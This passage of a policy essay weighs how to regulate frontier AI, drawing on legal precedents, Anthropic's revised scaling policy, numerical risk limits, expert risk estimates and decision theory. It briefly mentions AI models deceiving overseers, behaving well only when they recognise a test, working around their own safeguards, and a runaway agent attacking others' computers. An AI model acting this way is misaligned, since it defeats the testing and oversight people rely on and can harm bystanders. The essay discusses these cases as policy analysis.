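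The rule about defamation shows that such a list can go far beyond what the original argument supports. Russell's testimony describes ChatGPT falsely accusing an American law professor of sexual harassment and falsely stating that an Australian mayor had been convicted of bribery. He concludes that systems which defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". In 2023 any chatbot could invent a false story about a real person, so a strict version of this rule would probably have removed all of them. Defamation can ruin a life, but it isn't grave enough to justify saying "so be it" to the loss of an entire industry. Courts usually deal with it by awarding damages. The argument from grave harm supports only standards meant to prevent such harm, so a legislature would have to defend the rest of the list separately.

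Another objection is that rules for new products often exempt older, dangerous ones. Suppose a city refuses to license a new kind of boiler because its maker can't prove that it will never explode, while thousands of old boilers, which explode more often, stay in use. Residents are then less safe than they would be if the new boilers replaced the old ones. An AI rule that applied only to new models could likewise leave an older model with weaker safeguards on sale. Russell partly avoids this problem because he would also withdraw existing systems that cross a red line. But the rule could still block a new AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, because those people don't have to demonstrate that they meet the standard.

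A standard may also demand *proof of a negative*. Russell wants developers to prove that a system will not do certain things, and since tests that find no problems can't prove that, he hopes for mathematical proof. In proof-carrying code, a programmer attaches a proof that the program has some property, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Russell imagines chips that would "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". This can work when programmers can state the property exactly, for instance that the program never writes outside its own part of memory. But whether a sentence defames somebody depends on whether it is false, and a chip cannot check that by examining the program. For a rule like a ban on defamation, a legislature can ask for strong evidence but should not demand proof.

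Some opponents of licensing draw a broader conclusion from this uncertainty. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a critique of proposals to set standards for developing and deploying frontier models, recommends openness, humility, wide consultation and responses that change as people learn more. Learning by experience is a good policy when people can correct their mistakes, but Russell's case is strongest when they can't.

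### When the law refused the excuse

Companies have told legislators and courts before that a standard was impossible to meet. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No manufacturer then had a production car that could do this. Lawyers call such a rule a *technology-forcing standard* because it requires more than industry can do at the time, so industry must invent a way to comply or stop. Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a one-year delay to companies that had made good-faith efforts, if the technology was not available.

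The carmakers asked for the delay, and the EPA refused. In 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency. Judge Harold Leventhal reasoned that wrongly granting a delay would leave the air somewhat dirtier for a year, while wrongly refusing one might shut down a large part of the car industry. He thought the wrongful refusal would be worse, and held that the agency had not adequately supported its prediction that the companies could comply. The EPA then granted the delay but imposed interim limits, with stricter ones in California.

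Even the interim limits led carmakers to fit most American cars of the 1975 model year with catalytic converters. A converter sits in the exhaust system, where a coating of platinum or a similar metal helps turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA also made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol. The industry had called the original limits impossible, but after several more postponements it met those on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide when they took effect around 1980 and 1981, about five years late. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. The EPA now describes new cars as roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants.

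This is the best precedent for Russell's view, but it had advantages that an AI standard would lack. The engineer Eugene Houdry had already developed catalytic converters in the 1950s, so carmakers had existing technology to build on. Regulators could measure a car's emissions in a laboratory, in grams per mile. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether a model would deceive its overseers.

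Technology forcing has also failed. In 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they offered for sale there in 1998 emit no exhaust, which in practice meant electric cars. Batteries weren't good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped that deadline. Companies know that governments often move a deadline rather than close an industry that can't meet it.

The US Supreme Court considered closure directly in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976). An electric utility serving St. Louis said it could not meet Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. Low-sulphur coal had become scarce, and the utility would have to spend more than $500 million on cleaning equipment that it considered unreliable. The Court held unanimously that the EPA could not reject a state's clean-air plan on the grounds that companies were unable to comply with it. Justice Thurgood Marshall relied partly on a Senate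 committee's conclusion that existing polluters "should meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

That is very close to "so be it", and it came from a legislature rather than a campaigner. The Court still left the utility the option of asking the state for an exemption. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the ruling but found it hard to believe that Congress would stick to its position if a city were about to lose its electricity. He pointed out that a blackout could harm public health more than the dirty air would. AI developers may be able to make a similar argument once hospitals and power grids depend on their models. The argument is weak for a model that hasn't been built, because nobody depends on it yet.

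Food law went further. Under the Delaney clause of 1958, the US government may not treat a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, and a company can't comply by using less of it. The clause doesn't cover substances that federal officials had approved for the same use before 1958, because Congress excluded them from the definition of "food additive". The rule remained enforceable for decades, as people can do without a particular food colouring. But in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the EPA had to apply it to four pesticides even though the agency considered the cancer risk trivial. With widely used pesticides now threatened, Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996 and substituted a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

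### When the law accepted it

Under American law, sellers are normally liable for injuries from a defective product even if they were careful. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the American Law Institute's influential summary of judge-made law, makes an exception for *unavoidably unsafe products*, which nobody knows how to make safe. Its example is the Pasteur treatment for rabies, which could badly injure the patient. Selling it is justified because rabies itself leads to a dreadful death. A seller who prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings is not liable merely because the treatment is dangerous.

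An AI developer that called its models unavoidably unsafe would have a weaker case for this exception than a drug company does. A rabies patient accepts the risk of treatment to escape a greater risk from the disease, and a bad reaction harms nobody else. A runaway agent may attack the computers of people who have never heard of the company that made it. The exception also concerns who pays for an injury, and a drug company must still get its drug approved.

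The Supreme Court was more sympathetic to industry in the benzene case of 1980, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the federal workplace safety agency knew of no exposure that was certainly harmless, so it cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1, which it considered the lowest feasible level. The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He put the burden of proof on the agency rather than industry, and required it to show a significant risk at the old limit before lowering it.

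The ruling weighs against treating missing proof of safety as proof of danger. But the justices were interpreting a particular statute, and Congress could write one for AI that puts the burden of proof on developers. The ruling also preserved the old limit only until 1987, when the agency returned with better evidence and adopted the limit of 1 part per million.

In its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a problem more like the one AI poses. The government wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, a new type with little operating experience, at Kalkar. A lower court asked whether the law that allowed the state to license the reactor was constitutional, and the Constitutional Court upheld the law. The judges reasoned that demanding rules that exclude every danger with absolute certainty would fail to recognize the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost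 any licensing of technology. They concluded that once the state has done what practical reason requires, citizens have to bear the remaining risk.

Russell worries in his testimony that nobody knows how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that AGI stays safe. As a legal standard, absolute certainty would fail the German judges' test in Kalkar. But in the same decision the court also held that a plant must have whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary, and that the authority may not grant a licence if engineers cannot yet build them, so what is currently feasible does not limit what the law may require.

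German nuclear law therefore excuses an inability to remove the last trace of risk, but not an inability to provide a necessary precaution. The same rule seems right for AI. A company whose model has passed every serious test shouldn't lose its licence because some unknown failure is conceivable. But if experts agree that a powerful model needs reliable containment, and no company can contain it, that inability is a reason to wait. The hard part will be getting experts to agree on which precautions are necessary, which was easier for nuclear engineers.

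### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic voluntarily accepted a rule much like Russell's. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out safety levels for AI models, loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous abilities would require stricter protections. The company warned that meeting the higher levels might take research breakthroughs, because affirmative evidence that a model is safe was "generally not possible today". It promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it became able to build them before it could follow the required safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

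Under its 2023 policy, the company also measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. It stated in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk acceptable from its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of research ability at which the policy required an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned goals. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy that removed the unconditional promise to pause.

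The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declines to commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

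Anthropic is able to stop, but argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. That may be true, but only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces danger by more than its models add, and the company has a large financial interest in believing that it does. The argument is also weaker against a law than against a promise, because a law would also stop Anthropic's domestic competitors. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should ultimately judge every frontier developer's case for safety, and that countries should harmonise their rules.

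In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a "rather negative" initial reaction but also points out that the company did not weaken any existing protection. Both points seem fair. The protections for existing models remained, but outsiders lost the assurance about future ones, which was the main reason to want a promise.

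In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve the report if Anthropic thinks the whole industry is imposing a high risk and it relies heavily on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it did hold back in the autumn of 2026, when it delayed pretraining by six weeks.

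Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor will soon have such a model.

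## How much risk is tolerable

The German judges in the *Kalkar* case did not say how much remaining risk citizens must bear. Some risk is unavoidable, so anyone who writes a safety standard has to set a numerical limit on that risk or find a substitute for one. Regulators in older industries have done both for decades.

### Limits and their units

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures, meaning any that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing", to one per billion flight hours. This limit applies to each kind of failure separately. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about a hundred kinds, so the limit for all of them together is one failure per ten million flight hours.

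American nuclear regulators set risk limits per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the limits as one in 10,000 for a failure that damages the core and one in a million for a large release of radiation. The United States has a little over ninety reactors, so it could expect about one damaged core a century even if every operator stayed just within the core-damage limit.

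NASA accepts a chance of up to 1 in 270 per mission of killing the crew, according to a former ExxonMobil engineer writing in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. The engineer adds that the real failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100, and that everyone involved knows it.

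Limits on chemicals are often stated as concentrations or doses rather than probabilities. British regulators have limited the concentration of chemicals in workplace air, averaged over eight hours or fifteen minutes. An international guideline for medicines allows 1.5 micrograms a day of an impurity that may damage DNA, a dose meant to keep the extra lifetime risk of cancer below 1 in 100,000.

How AI's risk compares with any of these figures depends on the unit used. Suppose a company estimates that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe during the year before its successor replaces it. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance is about 11 in a billion per hour, or eleven times the aviation limit. Now suppose that a million copies of the model are running at any moment. Aviation counts risk per hour of use, and by that count the chance is about one in 88 trillion, so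 the same model looks almost 90,000 times safer than the limit requires.

Measuring risk per hour suits aircraft because each flight is a separate exposure, and a crash kills a few hundred people at most. Releasing an AI model is a single decision, and the worst outcome could affect everybody at once. Reliability engineers usually convert risks to yearly figures, which makes them easier to compare. For AI, they would also have to say whether the figure covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

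### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out a general scheme for deciding how much risk to allow. It sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out an *unacceptable* risk whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A *broadly acceptable* risk is so small that inspectors would not usually ask for more precautions. Between them is the *tolerable* region, where people put up with a risk for a benefit and expect somebody to control it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which applies the scheme to reactors, warns in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that tolerable does not mean acceptable, because a tolerable risk still needs to be reviewed regularly and reduced when possible.

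| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | HSE |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | HSE |
| Accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | no figure | HSE |
| Accident killing 100 or more people at one nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | ONR |

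These figures are guidelines, and most industries do far better. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. The figure for 50 deaths comes from Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers decided the danger from a cluster of industrial plants was just tolerable after improvements. It reflects a political judgment about one place, and HSE says it may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam.

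A company that stays under the limits must still reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, stopping only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE treats *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) as the key case on this duty. In that case, an unsupported stretch of underground road had given way and killed a miner. The Court of Appeal counted time and trouble, as well as money, as part of the effort.

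The courts have not said how far a cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate, but ONR starts from a factor of ten for high risks. Suppose that 100 workers each face a 1 in 2,000 chance of death a year, and that a new barrier would halve that risk for twenty years. On average the barrier would prevent half a death (100 × 1/4,000 × 20). HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is worth about £500,000. With a factor of ten, the company must install the barrier unless it costs more than about £5 million.

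Critics say the duty has no limit in practice. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a government taskforce led by John Fingleton complained about costly measures that go far beyond what the principle requires. Nuclear companies rarely challenge the regulator because they fear delay and bad publicity, so standards keep rising and become entrenched. According to the review's official summary, the taskforce wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define tolerable risk for the whole country. Ministers accepted much of this in March 2026. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that they plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

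The scheme also leaves out sabotage and theft. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to them because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences, and nobody has a failure rate for such attacks. Much of the worry about AI concerns people who would misuse a model, or models that work around their own safeguards. These problems most resemble the part of nuclear regulation that the numerical framework does not cover.

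### Why AI developers measure capabilities instead

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company could promise that releasing a model would not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 1 in 1,000. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are capability thresholds. Lawmakers also use a cruder measure, the amount of computation that went into training. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Koessler and colleagues think computation is useful for deciding which models to examine, but that it predicts danger too poorly to be used for deciding which to allow.

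By June 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, but no company appeared to have a clear limit on the probability of harm, mainly because capabilities are easier to measure. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that one of them succeeds is then about 1 in 1,000. If the risk threshold allows an increase of another 1 in 1,000, the model may double each group's chance but no more. A company could check this by asking volunteers to attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. But the company can't count the groups, and if there are really a hundred, the model may raise each one's chance by only a tenth.

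Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use calculations like this one to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Chemical regulators have long done something similar. HSE limits the dose workers breathe in because it seldom knows how likely a given dose is to cause cancer or asthma. Toxicologists can look for a dose that does no observable harm and set the limit below it to allow for uncertainty, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for a model's abilities.

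Companies may also have made this choice because publishing a risk threshold would mean disclosing how many deaths they were prepared to accept, and no company wants to do that. In December 2025 the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company's "High" level corresponds to a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance of disaster. The level could also be too strict, since a dangerous ability does little harm if the people who would misuse it can't access the model.

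A published risk estimate can still be deliberately low. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. NASA's managers once put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. After the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times in total, and two of those flights killed everyone on board.

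### The Faust parameter

A few people have said how much risk of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, they would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, gave theLIMIT he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called it his *Faust parameter*, after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, and wrote that it "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

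Readers confused Aaronson's Faust parameter, which is the risk he would accept, with his forecast, which is the same number. He forecasts about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says he reached that figure by taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product, here about 2.2%) of 50%, which his friends who fear AI might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. He was half joking, but few forecasts in this field have a much firmer basis.

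The mathematician Olle Häggström examines limits of this kind in Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He starts with a probability that sounds tiny. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and few people would approve a product that was certain to kill 8,000 customers. Häggström gives this calculation serious weight but does not think it settles the matter, because multiplying a minute probability by an enormous harm can justify almost anything. If the calculation includes the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future, the same one-in-a-million chance amounts to 10 billion expected lives lost. With the largest estimates of the future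 population, even a probability of 1 in 10^30 would amount to trillions, and ordinary acts such as crossing a street would count as irresponsible.

His criticism of the 2% figure needs no such large numbers. If Sam Altman may take a 2% risk with one model, he may presumably take it again with the next, and so may his competitors. The chance of surviving one release is 0.98, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 releases is

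1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.51.

Humanity would then be slightly more likely to be extinct than alive. This assumes that each release carries an independent 2% risk. If the danger depends instead on a single unknown fact, such as whether a training method is sound, surviving the first release is good evidence about the others, and the total risk grows more slowly. It could also grow faster if later models are more powerful.

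Aaronson gave his 2% figure for one very large bargain, so the calculation is an objection to applying it to each release. A regulator could avoid the problem by limiting the total risk. To keep the total from 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. The companies would then have to divide up the allowance, and each would have a reason to claim a large share.

Even as a total, 2% is high by British standards. Spread over ten years, it gives each person about a 1 in 500 chance of death a year, which is twenty times HSE's limit for the public and twice its limit for workers. The MIRI engineer says that Arthur Compton, who helped lead the project to build the atomic bomb, set a far lower limit and decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. Häggström does not name a limit, but he thinks the present risk from AI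 is well into double-digit percentages.

### What 272 experts estimated

The largest recent attempt to estimate such risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 kinds. For each kind, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world.

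The experts estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe twice, once assuming that nobody adds new precautions and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Without new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 were still at 5% or more. The average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at designing weapons, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive races between developers.

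Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years intolerable. That is about 2% a year, some 2,000 times ONR's limit for an accident that kills 100 people. Even if the experts had overestimated a hundredfold, the true chance would still be about equal to HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50. However, the British limits apply to a single site, while the experts were judging AI worldwide. The experts' estimates also cover catastrophes that kill no one, such as a financial loss on the scale of Hurricane Katrina's, which was more than $100 billion. The 12% is therefore not a chance of extinction and is not comparable to Aaronson's 2%.

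The estimates themselves may also be unreliable. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people may worry more than other experts do. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The description of "pragmatic" precautions was brief, so different experts probably imagined different policies, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which policies would work. Readers also cannot combine the 24 figures into one probability, because the categories overlap and nobody asked the experts for a joint estimate. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe about 71% likely.

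The study is decent evidence that many people who work on AI risk think catastrophe is far more likely than regulators would accept from a chemical plant, but their estimates are a poor guide to how often catastrophes will happen. The last round ended before the incidents of summer 2026, which might have changed some answers in either direction.

### Benefits, and who receives them

A fixed limit doesn't account for what people gain from an activity or what they would do without it. HSE itself points out that electricity kills several people in Britain every year but saves many more by lighting homes and running life-support machines. Behrens and Özcan found that governments that set limits for reactors and medicines also weigh benefits. Driverless cars that kill some people may still be worth allowing if human drivers kill more.

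The same reasoning can apply to extinction. Aaronson thought the chance of existential catastrophe this century was well above 2% even before modern AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. Suppose it is 10% without AI, and that AI would halve it while adding a 2% danger of its own. The total would be about 7%, so a rule that forbade any technology with a 2% risk would make catastrophe more likely. Aaronson gives AI at least as good a chance of saving humanity as of destroying it. But the comparison depends on how much AI would reduce the other dangers, which is no easier to estimate than the danger from AI. It also leaves out the option of building the same AI later and more safely.

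Defenders of fixed limits reply that a large total benefit does not show that a risk is fair to the people who bear it. A chemical works may be worth £100 million a year to its owners and customers, but those gains do not make a family living beside the fence any safer. HSE therefore starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and it weighs costs against benefits only when the risk is below the limit this sets. Cost-benefit analysis alone would set no limit, since a big enough gain could outweigh any risk to a few people.

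This reply works well against arguments from profit or convenience. It is weaker when the people who bear a risk also receive the benefit, as nearly everyone does with electricity, and as everyone would if AI really did make extinction less likely. Aaronson's original bargain is harder to defend because the benefit is knowledge, and people with no interest in humanity's greatest questions would run the same 2% risk as he does without being asked.

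## Deciding when the probability of harm is unknown

A regulator could apply a limit like Aaronson's 2% only if somebody could estimate how risky a given system is. It would also need a reason to choose 2% rather than 1% or 5%, which depends on the system's benefits. When people know the probabilities, the standard method in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

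### The permission threshold

Suppose a system brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and does harm *H* if it is not, and the chance that it is unsafe is *p*. Refusing it brings nothing either way. Permitting it has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*,

which is above zero when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

This fraction is the *permission threshold*, the highest chance of harm worth accepting for that benefit. If *B* is 100 and *H* is 10,000, both in millions of pounds, the threshold is 100/10,100, or just under 1%. If *p* is 2%, the expected value of permitting the system is 98 − 200 = −102, so the regulator should refuse.

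That refusal is probably a false refusal, since 98 in 100 such systems are safe. It is still the right decision, because the two unsafe systems would do more than twice as much harm as the 98 safe ones would do good.

The formula can also be used to infer the ratio of *H* to *B* from a threshold. A threshold of 2% implies that *H* is 49 times *B*, so by this rule Aaronson would be treating an existential catastrophe as about 49 times as bad as the answers to humanity's greatest questions are good.

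### Testing first, and the value of waiting

Suppose the regulator can also order a test. It uses up 10 of the benefit because it delays the release, but it catches nine in ten unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. A safe system now brings 90, and the chance that an unsafe one slips through is 0.2%. If the regulator permits whatever passes, the expected value is

0.98 × 90 − 0.002 × 10,000 = 88.2 − 20 = +68.2.

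A system that the regulator should refuse if untested is therefore worth permitting once it has passed the test. The test would need to catch only about 56% of unsafe systems to justify release, so it could be much worse and still be useful. But if half of the unsafe systems recognised the test and behaved well during it, the test would catch only 45% of them, and the expected value would fall to −21.8. For AI, whether testing can justify release may therefore depend on whether models can tell when they are being tested.

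The best choice changes with *p*:

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release at once | Test first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +95.0 | +89.5 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +49.5 | +84.6 | 0 |
| 2% | −102 | +68.2 | 0 |
| 10% | −910 | −19 | 0 |

At 0.5% the system is below the permission threshold, so releasing it immediately is better than never releasing it. Testing it first is better than immediate release by about 35. Immediate release is the best choice only when *p* is below about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the original threshold. A regulator can therefore have good reason to hold back a system it expects to do more good than harm.

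Waiting is worth this much because the harm in the example is irreversible. Suppose instead that benefits and harms both build up evenly over ten years, that the test takes the first year, and that the regulator can stop the harm by withdrawing the system. At 0.5%, releasing the system at once and withdrawing it if the test goes badly has an expected value of about 90, compared with about 85 for waiting for the result. People may as well start now and watch closely if they can easily undo a mistake, but if they can't, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*.

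Waiting also has to produce evidence to be worthwhile. OpenAI found some kinds of misbehaviour only after its staff began using a model, and keeping that model switched off for a year would not have revealed them. A small, closely monitored release might reveal such misbehaviour, but it is suitable only if any harm it could do would also be small.

Sunstein (2024) notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that White House guidance in force until 2023 allowed American agencies to defer a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs too. He adds that an agency would ideally compare the costs and benefits of waiting, but usually can't because it lacks the information it is waiting for.

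### When nobody can supply the number

All these calculations need a value for *p*. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has written about precaution for decades, thinks nobody has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and he doubts that people who treat probability as a degree of belief can do better.

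Some economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. A regulator that bans a model, for instance, behaves as if *p* were above the threshold. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He seems right, because a probability inferred from a decision can't also be the reason for making it.

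Partial knowledge is often enough, though. With a benefit of 100 and a harm of 10,000, a regulator that knows only that *p* is between 2% and 10% can rule out immediate release, because the whole range is above the threshold. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, the regulator cannot decide by this rule, because the threshold falls inside the range. In a similar example from Sunstein, a technology would cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake even if nobody knew where in that range the benefits would fall.

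One traditional way to assign an unknown probability is to treat every possibility as equally likely. The result then depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is "safe" and "unsafe", the probability of harm is 50%. If the list divides "unsafe" into accident, misuse and loss of control, the probability rises to 75%, even though the evidence is the same.

The rule also fails if *H* has no upper limit. As *H* grows, the permission threshold shrinks towards zero, and if extinction counts as infinitely bad, the rule forbids any system that has any chance of causing it. But refusing the system may also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for instance because the system would have helped to stop a pandemic. Then both options are infinitely bad, and the rule can't rank them.

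A regulator can be more cautious than the standard rule without abandoning probabilities. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. In one version, the chooser weights the better outcome by the square of its probability and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. For a benefit of 100 and a harm of 10,000, this lowers the highest permissible probability of harm from about 1% to about 0.5%. Buchak thinks that people who make policy for future generations, whose attitudes to risk they can't know, should be about as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Her rule still counts benefits, so a large enough benefit can justify a risk, but like the standard rule, it can't be applied without a value for *p*.

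### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is meant for people who don't know the probability of harm. It is a family of rules, and Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all of them: a threat, how much people must know about the link between an activity and that threat, and a remedy. For example, a rule for AI might require a developer to keep a model off the open internet (the remedy) if there is some experimental evidence (the state of knowledge) that the model could help to cause mass deaths (the threat). The rule would be far stricter if any possibility of mass deaths were enough to trigger it, or if the remedy were a ban on training.

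The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The usual example of a strong form comes from a 1998 meeting of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread in the United States. They agreed that threats of harm to health or the environment call for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives both texts in full.

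Neither text gives a regulator much guidance. Turner and Hartzell note that a company can comply with the Rio wording without taking any precautions, as long as it gives some excuse other than scientific uncertainty. The Wingspread wording requires action, but leaves open who must pay for it, what counts as a threat and how much precaution is enough. Turner and Hartzell suspect that any version precise enough to settle these questions will be implausible.

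Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability of extinction, but say it is generally agreed to be above zero. This premise is weak because almost any disaster has a probability above zero.

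### Two objections

Manson objects to the version that requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. Critics of the wager reply that God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Precautions have the same problem because they might also lead to a catastrophe. For example, a ban on advanced AI might drive the work into secret laboratories with no safety staff, so a rule that forbids the AI because a catastrophe is possible would also forbid the ban.

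A defender of the precautionary principle could answer Manson by ignoring far-fetched possibilities, but this would not answer Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), which uses ordinary, well-supported risks as examples. Long drug trials protect patients from bad drugs but keep good ones from people who are ill. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Since a strong precautionary principle forbids both the activity and the ban, Sunstein concludes that it gives no guidance, and that people think it does only because they look at one risk at a time.

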